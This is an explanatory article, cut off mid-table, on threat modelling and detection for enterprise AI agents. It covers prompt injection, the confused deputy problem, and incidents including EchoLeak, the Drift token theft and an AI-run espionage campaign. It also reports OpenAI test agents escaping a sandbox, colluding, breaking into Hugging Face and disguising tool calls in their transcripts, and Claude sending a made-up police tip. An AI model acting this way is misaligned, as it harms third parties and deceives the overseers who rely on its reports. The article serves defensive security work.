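# Enterprise threat models for AI agents: detecting prompt injection and suspicious patterns of data access

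## Who acts in an enterprise threat model

An enterprise threat model is a structured description of what an organisation protects, who might attack it and by what routes, and which controls and alarms cover each route. Security teams usually write one while they design a system and revise it as the system changes. They usually assume that whoever acts in the system is a person who logs in to an account, chooses to open a file or send a payment, and leaves a record under their own name.

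AI agents fit that picture badly. An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a file search, a database query or an email, with or without a person prompting each one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to check with a human. Companies now run agents inside mailboxes, document stores and code repositories, sometimes on an employee's credentials and sometimes on the agent's own. An attacker who can steer such an agent gains its access without stealing a password. Security practitioners disagree about how threat models should change in response, largely because they disagree about whether watching what an agent reads and does can reveal that it has been misled.

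### Threat modelling before agents

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to identify assets before considering attacks. For most companies, the assets include customer records, source code, money and the ability to keep working. Teams then consider who the attackers are, what they want, and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. A criminal seeking a ransom will try different routes from a resentful employee looking for the salary list.

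Engineers find the routes by drawing a data-flow diagram, with boxes for people and programs, symbols for data stores, and arrows for whatever moves between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that they trust to different degrees. One boundary runs between the public internet and the company's mail server, another between an employee's laptop and the payroll database. Engineers do most of their work on these boundaries, because the receiving side must accept or reject what arrives.

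STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999, names six things that can go wrong at a crossing:

- Spoofing: an attacker poses as another person or program.
- Tampering: an attacker alters data or code.
- Repudiation: someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: data reaches someone who has no right to it.
- Denial of service: an attacker makes a system unusable for its rightful users.
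- Elevation of privilege: someone gains powers beyond those the organisation gave them.

The controls against these threats rely on ordinary accounts, access tokens, audit logs and central monitoring. An account ties a set of permissions to an identity. When the account holder logs in, the system issues an access token, a piece of data that a program presents with each later request in place of the password. Services record requests in an audit log, typically with the account, action, object and time. A central monitoring system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects logs from across the company, compares them with rules or past behaviour, and raises alerts for analysts to investigate.

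### From a person's decision to an agent's

This machinery assumes that a person decides to do something, logs in and acts, and that the service logs the act under that person's account. If the log shows a clerk's account opening the payroll file at three in the morning, the analyst wants to know whether the clerk did it or a thief with the clerk's password, but in both cases a person chose to open the file.

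An agent may start a task in response to an employee's request, an incoming email, a schedule or another program. Vo (2026) reports in *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* that coding work at the payments company Stripe can begin from a document, a ticket, a chat conversation or one emoji reaction. Agents there then produce roughly 1,300 proposed code changes a week with no human help before review.

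Once a task starts, the agent gathers content, such as the email, documents from a search and perhaps a web page. All of it enters the model's context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. The model then issues a tool call, a request to an outside function. The service behind the tool checks the token, performs the action and logs it. The result goes back into the context and the model makes its next call, so one task can lead to dozens of calls that no person chose.

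| | Person at a keyboard | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the task | The person's decision | A request, an email, a schedule or another program |
| Whose credentials | The person's own login | A token that an employee has delegated, or the agent's own account |
| What shapes the next action | The person's judgement | Everything in the model's context, including text by outsiders |
| What the log shows | An act under the name of whoever chose it | Many tool calls under an account whose holder may have chosen none of them |

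When an agent uses an employee's token, it is no longer safe to assume that the account holder chose the action. The log can show the employee's name beside a file the employee has never heard of. Repudiation is unusual in this case because the employee can truthfully deny the action.

Agents also work faster than people. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that continuously read and write at high frequency, and that programmatically create and tear down whole working environments, on databases designed for human workflows. Many data-theft alarms rely on counting events. A rule that fires when an account opens 200 files in an hour is a reasonable way to detect a human thief, but it would fire all day if applied to agents.

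An agent's action can be authorised without anyone having intended it. A permission check establishes only that an account may open a file, and employers have long assumed that staff mostly open files because their work requires it. Insider theft already made that assumption unreliable, and agents weaken it further, partly because of how developers set them up. RK (2026) observes in *AI agents are exposing a security gap* that many integrations run on broad keys and service accounts because broad access is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. An agent that holds such a key has permission for many actions that nobody had in mind.

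The diagram needs new parts. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to map how the system assembles its prompts, where it takes in outside data, which tools it can call, and where a human must approve. This puts a trust boundary inside the model's context, which is awkward because the employee's request and a stranger's email appear there together as text.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

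Attackers exploit that boundary through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model themselves, such as when a customer tries to talk a support chatbot into revealing other people's orders. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else. RK's examples include a PDF, an email signature and a product review. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to something it will read. Attackers could exploit EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, just by sending an email.

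The weakness comes from how language models take in text. According to Microsoft, traditional software treats untrusted input as data, while an AI system receives conversation and instruction as a single stream. A well-written database program can keep a customer's name separate from the command that looks it up, so no name can become a command. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train a model to respect the label, but the model still has to interpret both the label and the text, and nothing enforces the separation as the database program does.

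RK argues that the model is rarely the weak point, and that a more capable, better-aligned one would leave all these problems in place. This is plainly right about broad permissions and missing logs. It goes too far about prompt injection, because a model that reliably ignored planted instructions, if one can be built, would block the attack regardless of the system around it.

Computer security has an older name for the general pattern, the confused deputy. Norm Hardy, a programmer who had worked at the time-sharing company Tymshare, described an example in 1988. A compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the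 billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records with that output.

In Hardy's example, a compiler wrote to a file that its user had no right to touch. The operating system allowed the write because it checked the compiler's authority rather than the user's. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system, with no way to specify which it was relying on for a particular write.

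An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding an employee's access to the file store is in the same position as the compiler. It is worse off in one respect, because it can take an instruction from any sentence in any document, in any language, while the compiler could go wrong only through a file name. In STRIDE's terms, the sender of the email has elevated their privilege, and the usual result is information disclosure. Defences against spoofing don't catch this, because the account, the token and the agent are all genuine.

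### How many actions agents begin

Calls to rebuild threat models around agents often start from the claim that people no longer initiate most actions in company systems. Surveys of how many employees use AI cannot test this, because they count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone whose agents run all night. Counts of the actions themselves are better evidence, but the several that exist for 2026 differ widely because they count different things.

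Software development has the most data. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, developers propose changes as "pull requests", which a project accepts or rejects. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats this figure as a minimum because it counts only agents it can detect. Its activity totals generally cover both private and public projects (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

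Counts based on public traces are far lower. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests and found traces of an agent in 17.8%. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the open-source packages that other software depends on most. In July 2026, 5.32% of commits (saved sets of changes) in these repositories included a declaration of AI use, and only 0.41% listed an autonomous agent as author. Over the year, the median active repository had no declared AI use, and ten repositories accounted for about 41% of the cases.

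Part of the gap comes from undeclared use. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of how to detect commits by agents, advises researchers to treat counts of agent signatures as a lower bound, because later detection cannot recover removed signatures. Part of the gap is probably a real difference between new projects and old ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a large proportion of the new projects it sampled were built almost entirely by agents. But *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) notes, in explaining its choice of sample, that most GitHub repositories still show no trace of a coding agent.

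The shares are higher for databases, but the evidence is narrower because all of it comes from vendors describing their own products. Databricks reports that agents created 80% of the databases on Neon, a hosted service it owns, in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. They also created 97% of the branches, which are isolated copies for testing. Creating a database is very different from reading customer records in one, and only 19% of organisations had deployed agents, according to the same report.

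Queries are closer to the actions that matter for data theft. MotherDuck's *Agents don't query like humans do* reports that in February agents began to send more queries than people typed into the company's own interface, and that agents later sent 29 times as many. The comparison leaves out queries from other kinds of program. At ClickHouse, another database company, an agent platform handles about 70% of the queries to the internal data warehouse, and about 80% of the staff use its chat tool every day.

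Agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that arrive through Stripe's command-line tool, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. That tool is one of several channels, so the figure does not describe all of Stripe's API traffic. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that at Alpaca, a brokerage that customers reach through an API, agents' share of monthly API calls rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026.

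Osmonbekov also reports the much-repeated finding by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. This has little bearing on the premise because most bots are crawlers and scrapers that don't act on anyone's account. The security firm HUMAN classed about half of the traffic it saw as machine-made, but a company representative put the agentic part at about 2% in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026).

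There is less data on agents outside software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and developer interface. According to a summary by Cosmic, a software vendor, software engineering accounted for 49.7% of tool calls, back-office automation for 9.1%, and finance and accounting for 4.0%. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The study dates from February, before the summer surge that GitHub recorded, so the shares may well be different now. None of these sources has data on who opens an ordinary company's files, searches its mailboxes and sends its messages, which is what the company would most want to know.

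The premise is therefore false, or at least unproven, as a general statement. It holds for new software projects, some hosted databases, and analytical queries at firms that have built agents for the purpose. It does not hold for established open-source code, and nobody has shown that it holds for office work.

The word "initiate" also obscures the difference between starting a task and choosing its steps, which matters more than the percentages. When a ClickHouse employee asks a question in the chat tool, the employee starts the task and an agent chooses the query. People can therefore initiate nearly all tasks while choosing almost none of the individual steps, which are what audit logs record. The case for revising a threat model doesn't depend on agents producing most of the traffic. Once a single agent has access to the payroll files and an open mailbox, a security team can no longer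 assume that an account's actions were its holder's choice. As agents produce more of the traffic, alarms tuned to human habits also become less useful.

### A firm with 1,000 agents

The running example from here on is an imaginary firm that runs 1,000 agents, each of which reads 1,000 documents a day. Every agent can read incoming mail, search internal files and send messages. These three abilities are ordinary for an office assistant, and they are also all that a theft requires. Incoming mail lets strangers put text in front of the agent, search lets the agent find something worth stealing, and messaging gives it a way to send that out.

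Together, the agents read a million documents a day, which averages one document every 86 seconds for each agent over 24 hours. This scale changes how the firm should think about rare events, because an event with a one-in-a-million chance per document will happen about once a day. Risk managers traditionally multiply impact by likelihood, but Microsoft warns that this calculation gives false comfort in very large systems.

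Suppose the firm installs a detector that inspects each read and flags suspicious ones, and that 100 of the million reads one day belong to an attack. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Reads in one day | Part of an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures describe the result:

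- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags: 1,000 of 999,900, or about 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks: 90 of 1,090, or about 8%.
- The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, before any detector has looked at them: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

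A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as catching 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, yet an analyst at the firm would find that eleven of every twelve alerts were false, because the base rate of hostile reads is so low. If 10,000 of the day's reads were hostile, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would raise about 9,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, and its precision would be about 90%.

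The point applies to detectors of every kind. *Agent or Human?* recommends that researchers who test detectors of agent-written code report precision at the prevalence they observe. They usually report AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUC does not account for how rare the positives are, so it makes a detector look more useful than it is.

The table also counts each read separately, but a theft seldom consists of a single read. If the 100 hostile reads came from one agent copying one folder, the 90 true alerts would all belong to the same incident, and an analyst who followed up any one of them could find the rest. If they came from 100 agents reading one document each, the analyst's job would be far harder, but recall and precision per read would be the same.

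## Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 are a good test of a threat model because they went wrong in different ways. Two were demonstrations by researchers, and two were attacks by outsiders. In the fifth, agents broke into another company without any outsider steering them. For each incident, a security team would want to know what started the action, whose credentials it used, which steps looked legitimate on their own, what the logs recorded, and how anyone found out.

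### Two demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, calendars and files. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. Anyone who can email an employee can therefore add text that Copilot might retrieve.

Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak, that let a single email make Copilot disclose private data from its context without anyone clicking anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and they published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

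*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the demonstration got past several of Microsoft's existing defences against this kind of attack, one after another. These included a classifier that Microsoft had built to recognise injected instructions and a step that removes links from Copilot's output. Links are a risk because a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the server it points to.

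In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Each of those products combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Every agent at the imaginary firm has the same combination.

Copilot works with the access of the employee it is helping, so a permission check would not have detected a problem. It is normal for a mail server to accept an email and for an assistant to read files its user may open, but the combination caused the harm. There are no victim's logs to study, because this was a researchers' demonstration and nobody has found evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft learned of the flaw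 from the people who found it, not from an alarm.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a similar attack on Copilot a year later by a different team, Varonis Threat Labs. The team chained three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search so that one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. Staff learn to check where a link goes, but this one led to a real microsoft.com address, and The Next Web notes that filters were unlikely to flag it. After the click, Copilot searched material that the employee was entitled to see.

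Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical. Its numerical severity scores were more moderate, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). EchoLeak had scored 9.3. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June, so customers had nothing to install, and nobody had observed a real attack, according to ThreatCluster, a security news summary service.

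Both fixes blocked specific attack paths. The second demonstration came after Microsoft had fixed the flaw used in the first, which suggests that companies shouldn't assume outsiders can no longer steer a patched assistant.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 had many victims. Attackers stole OAuth tokens held by Drift, the AI chat agent of Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act inside another without the customer's password. Customers had used it to connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

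*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The attackers counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, then exported records, including up to 10,000 support cases in one query. A reporting tool might routinely run the same queries. The attackers then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services. Salesforce's logs could not record that search because the data had already left its systems.

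The content of the queries gave little sign of an attack, but the connections were more unusual. Google published a list of network addresses and program names from the attack. Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, while others belonged to Amazon and DigitalOcean, cloud providers that plenty of legitimate software uses. One of the program names was "Multi-Org-Fetcher". A company that knew where Drift normally connected from might have caught some of this early.

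The thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. Google advised customers to look for unusual activity by the account that Drift used and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries. An investigator could therefore find out what the account had done, although the thieves' actions were recorded under the Drift integration's name.

Larsen and colleagues do not explain how anyone first noticed the thefts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, twelve days after the first known theft. On August 28, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

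CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline, which is accurate but easy to misread. The thieves took the agent's tokens and ran their own scripts, without misleading the agent itself. They could have done the same with any integration that held such broad and lasting access. The case is good evidence about delegation but not about prompt injection. Delegation is the passing of limited authority from one principal (a person, program or agent on whose authority an action is carried out) to another.

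### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used an AI agent they controlled to do most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

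The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to standard security tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. The framework divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a credential or extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of the model. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. Each job looked like routine security work, and the model carried it out without the context that would have shown its purpose.

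Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to exploitation, and decided which data to take. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. The operators started these tasks and the agent chose most of the steps, as also happens when an employee asks a company chat tool a question.

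The operators used Anthropic accounts to reach the model. Inside the victims' networks, the agent collected credentials and tried them on other systems, so part of the intrusion would have looked like logins by genuine accounts. The agent sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims. It could map the campaign because all the jobs ran through its own service, however innocent each one looked. Each victim could see only the traffic that reached its own network, and Anthropic could see only the use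 of Claude. Anthropic does not report what the victims' alarms recorded. If the operators had spread the jobs across models from several companies, each provider would have seen less of the campaign.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without any outsider telling them to. The attackers in the other cases were, or could have been, people.

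OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the models did. The three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

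Some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents received much of their work from other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had taken on assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

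According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package store. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The agents used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers, collect more powerful credentials and download four private code repositories.

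Several of the steps were unremarkable on their own. The sandbox was partly meant to let agents download packages, the first credentials were valid, and strangers upload datasets to Hugging Face. After hosting a briefing by the company's staff, Evron notes in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that agents' legitimate use of the platform resembles an attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and a correlation between several signals exposed the compromise. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. Evron adds that alarms went off, but at the wrong level of urgency. These were weak signals, meaning they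 are only somewhat more likely to appear when an account or agent is compromised than when it is not. The case is evidence that a defender can combine such signals. It also shows the danger of combining them slowly, because the agents went from one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and from logs it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Few victims will be able to recover logs from such a machine.

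Even so, Hugging Face misjudged the agents' main motive when it inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. But in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had made a tool call appear to be a different command from the one that ran. All the examples were small-scale, but they should worry any organisation that relies on an agent's own transcript as evidence.

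OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about network scanning in the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found agents passing messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the package store failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days later.

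After Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its role only after another alarm, on July 19, about unusual identity-related requests in its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies matched them. This account of the alarms is OpenAI's own, since the independent investigation did not cover its response.

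Anthropic found milder behaviour of the same kind in its own models. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case the model sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

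A threat model that lists only outside attackers and disloyal staff does not cover these incidents. The agents at OpenAI had an assigned goal and access to tools, and they worked around a restriction that stood in their way. The closest human equivalent is an employee who breaks the rules to meet a target, but in this case hundreds of agents did so together within days.

### How often this happens

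A company deciding how much to spend on these threats needs a rate, and it can get very little of one from these cases.

The Copilot demonstrations show that an attack was possible on one product at one time, but not how many people tried it. The absence of known victims is mildly reassuring, but an employee had little chance of noticing an attack, since the only visible sign in SearchLeak was Copilot appearing to think. Published flaws also depend on where researchers look, and Copilot is an obvious place to look because it is so widely used.

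The thefts and the espionage show that criminals and states use these routes, but the number of incidents depends on what is counted. Drift was one theft of tokens, or hundreds of thefts of data if each affected customer is counted separately. The second count is more relevant to a single customer's security team, because the customer's risk depended on a supplier that hundreds of others shared. The espionage report covers only activity that one company caught on its own models, so it gives only a minimum count.

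Neither case involved indirect prompt injection. The Drift thieves had tokens and didn't need to manipulate a model, and the spies gave the model their instructions directly. Of the five incidents, only the two demonstrations involved an outsider steering a victim's assistant. The incidents therefore don't show how often criminals use indirect injection, and security teams would be wrong to cite Drift as proof that injection is widespread. Scanning websites or mailboxes for planted instructions would count attempts, but to count successful thefts, investigators would also have to connect the text an agent read to the data it then sent out.

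Agent misbehaviour is the only category with even a rough incident rate. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations that it believed involved internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real system, or about one per 47,000 transcripts, according to SecurityWeek. A scan of a batch that the first review had missed found a fourth.

This rate does not apply to the firm with 1,000 agents. The models in those tests had been told to attack something, unlike an office assistant. The assistant may also work for months with real mail and files, which gives it many more chances to go wrong.

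The agents in the Hugging Face case did not act independently, which also makes a rate per agent a poor guide. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent at most. But of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. When hundreds of agents can follow up on one agent's discovery, the imaginary firm might go a year without an incident and then have several hundred agents misbehave in one afternoon.

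### The five cases compared

| Case | What started it | Whose credentials | Steps that looked legitimate alone | What the logs held | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 (demonstration) | An outsider's email | The employee's access, through Copilot | Receiving mail; retrieving it; reading files the employee could open | No known victim, so no incident logs | Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft |
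| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 (theft) | Thieves with stolen tokens | Drift's tokens for its customers' systems | Counting and exporting customer records | Queries under Drift's account; the logs survived the deletion of query jobs | Google's account does not explain |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 (outside attack) | Human operators, who chose the targets | The operators' Claude accounts; credentials collected inside victims' networks | Scans, credential tests and data extraction, presented as security testing | Requests to Claude, on Anthropic's side; victims' logs are not public | Sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection |
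| SearchLeak, June 2026 (demonstration) | An employee's click on a crafted Microsoft link | The employee's access, through Copilot | Opening a real microsoft.com address; searching the employee's own data | No known victim, so no incident logs | Varonis disclosed it; Microsoft fixed it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (agent misbehaviour) | A test task, then messages from other agents | Exposed user credentials, then Hugging Face's own | Downloading packages; logging in with valid credentials; uploading datasets | More than 17,000 events at Hugging Face; agent transcripts at OpenAI, some with falsified entries | Correlated signals at Hugging Face; at OpenAI, a later alarm and matching credentials |

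## First view: give agents identities and extend the existing model

Two of these incidents depended on badly managed accounts. The Drift thieves used broad, long-lasting tokens, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials that users had left in a public dataset. Security teams have dealt with problems like these for decades, so one response to agents is to treat them as a new kind of account and manage them with existing methods.

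Under this view, a company keeps an inventory of its agents, makes a named employee responsible for each, and gives each its own identity with only the access its work requires. Credentials expire quickly, and the company logs and reviews what the agents do. Companies already do all this, with varying diligence, for employees, contractors and the service accounts that ordinary programs use.

Government cyber agencies from all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance support this view. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two agencies from the US and one each from the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend that organisations manage AI security within their existing frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware, communicate over ordinary networks, and so face many of the same threats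 as other IT. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, listed this recommendation first in its summary.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, takes a similar position for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to one service with an account from another. South finds that current standards work well when an employee's agent uses several tools inside one company, but less well when agents cross company boundaries or keep working long after the employee has moved on. Microsoft points teams with cooperating agents to Entra Agent ID, its product for managing agent identities, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

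The best argument for starting here is that companies have done so little of this work. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. The organisations rated their confidence in governing agents at 82%, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. Companies whose agents share a key can improve their security without new research.

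### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its job needs. A procurement agent can use the finance systems, email and contract files, so an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration: someone builds or sets up the system badly. A support agent keeps relying on permission checks from start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
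- Behaviour: an agent acts in a way its designers did not expect, with or without an attacker. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to clean up the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.
- Structure: failures spread between connected agents and tools. Agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and one of them then picks a malicious tool.
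- Accountability: nobody can work out what caused an action. Several agents handle a payment together, something goes wrong, and fragmented logs hide which step was at fault.

People who manage accounts already deal with privilege and configuration every day. Behaviour fits this view less well, because an ordinary account does only what the person or program using it does. The patching agent had a valid identity and used a permission that someone had given it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs, but only if someone had foreseen that an agent that installs patches might do so.

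The agencies say fairly little about threat modelling. They tell operators to work from current catalogues of attacks on agents, align new controls with existing frameworks, and rehearse the response to a compromised agent. They also concede that the catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents and that analysing a system one component at a time is not enough. To address these gaps, they suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for harmful interactions between parts, even when each part works as designed.

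Their monitoring advice is far more demanding. Operators should record prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning and every privilege change, and should raise alarms when an agent departs from its usual pattern or its stated intentions. They should also check agents' own reports against independent system logs, and keep the logs where agents cannot write to them. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised commands in their own transcripts, which is a good reason to follow these last two recommendations. But the agencies admit that such logs are huge and repetitive, and that useful signals are hard to find in them. At the example firm, document reads alone would add a million entries a day.

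### Redrawing the example firm

The firm begins with a register of its 1,000 agents. Each entry gives the agent's owner, its purpose, its tools and the data it may read. The agencies recommend refusing access to any agent or key that is not in the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. This comparison can reveal agents that employees started without telling anyone.

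The firm then decides what its agents must never do. Microsoft recommends this step because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. A rule such as "No agent sends payroll data outside the company" is useful because engineers can check each path in the diagram against it.

An older diagram would show the agent as one box between an employee and the file store. The new diagram separates the model from its three tools and from each source of content. It also shows the agent's memory, on the assumption that these agents keep notes between tasks. Each place the agent reads from now has its own trust boundary, and the firm can ask who is able to write there.

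| What the agent reads | Who can write it | Where the trust boundary runs |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee | Between the employee's login and the agent |
| Incoming mail | Anyone who has the address, including other agents | Between the mailbox and the model's context |
| Internal files | Employees, and outsiders whose documents employees have saved | Between the search tool and the context |
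| Memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read before | Between one task and the next |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever supplies or runs the tool, and whoever wrote the data it returns | Between the tool and the context |

Two more boundaries lie on the way out. The first is between the model's output and the tools, where text becomes an action with authority behind it. The second is between the messaging tool and recipients outside the company.

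Outsiders can write to four of the five sources in the table, at least indirectly. Firms are most likely to misjudge the file store. If a clerk saves a supplier's invoice in the accounts folder, the permission system treats it as an internal file, although an outsider wrote it. Even the employee's request may contain an outsider's text, as when the employee writes "please deal with this" above a forwarded email.

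Memory lets an attack affect an agent long after the agent reads the malicious message. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which an outsider's text entered the assistant's long-term memory and influenced its behaviour weeks later. An investigator who looked only at the task that went wrong would find no hostile email in it.

Tool suppliers are easy to overlook because people rarely think of a tool's description as content. But the model reads the description to decide which tool to use, and the agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies recommend writing descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

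### STRIDE and the newer catalogues

The firm can now run STRIDE over the agent as it would over any other part of the system.

| STRIDE threat | At the example firm | Familiar control |
|---|---|---|
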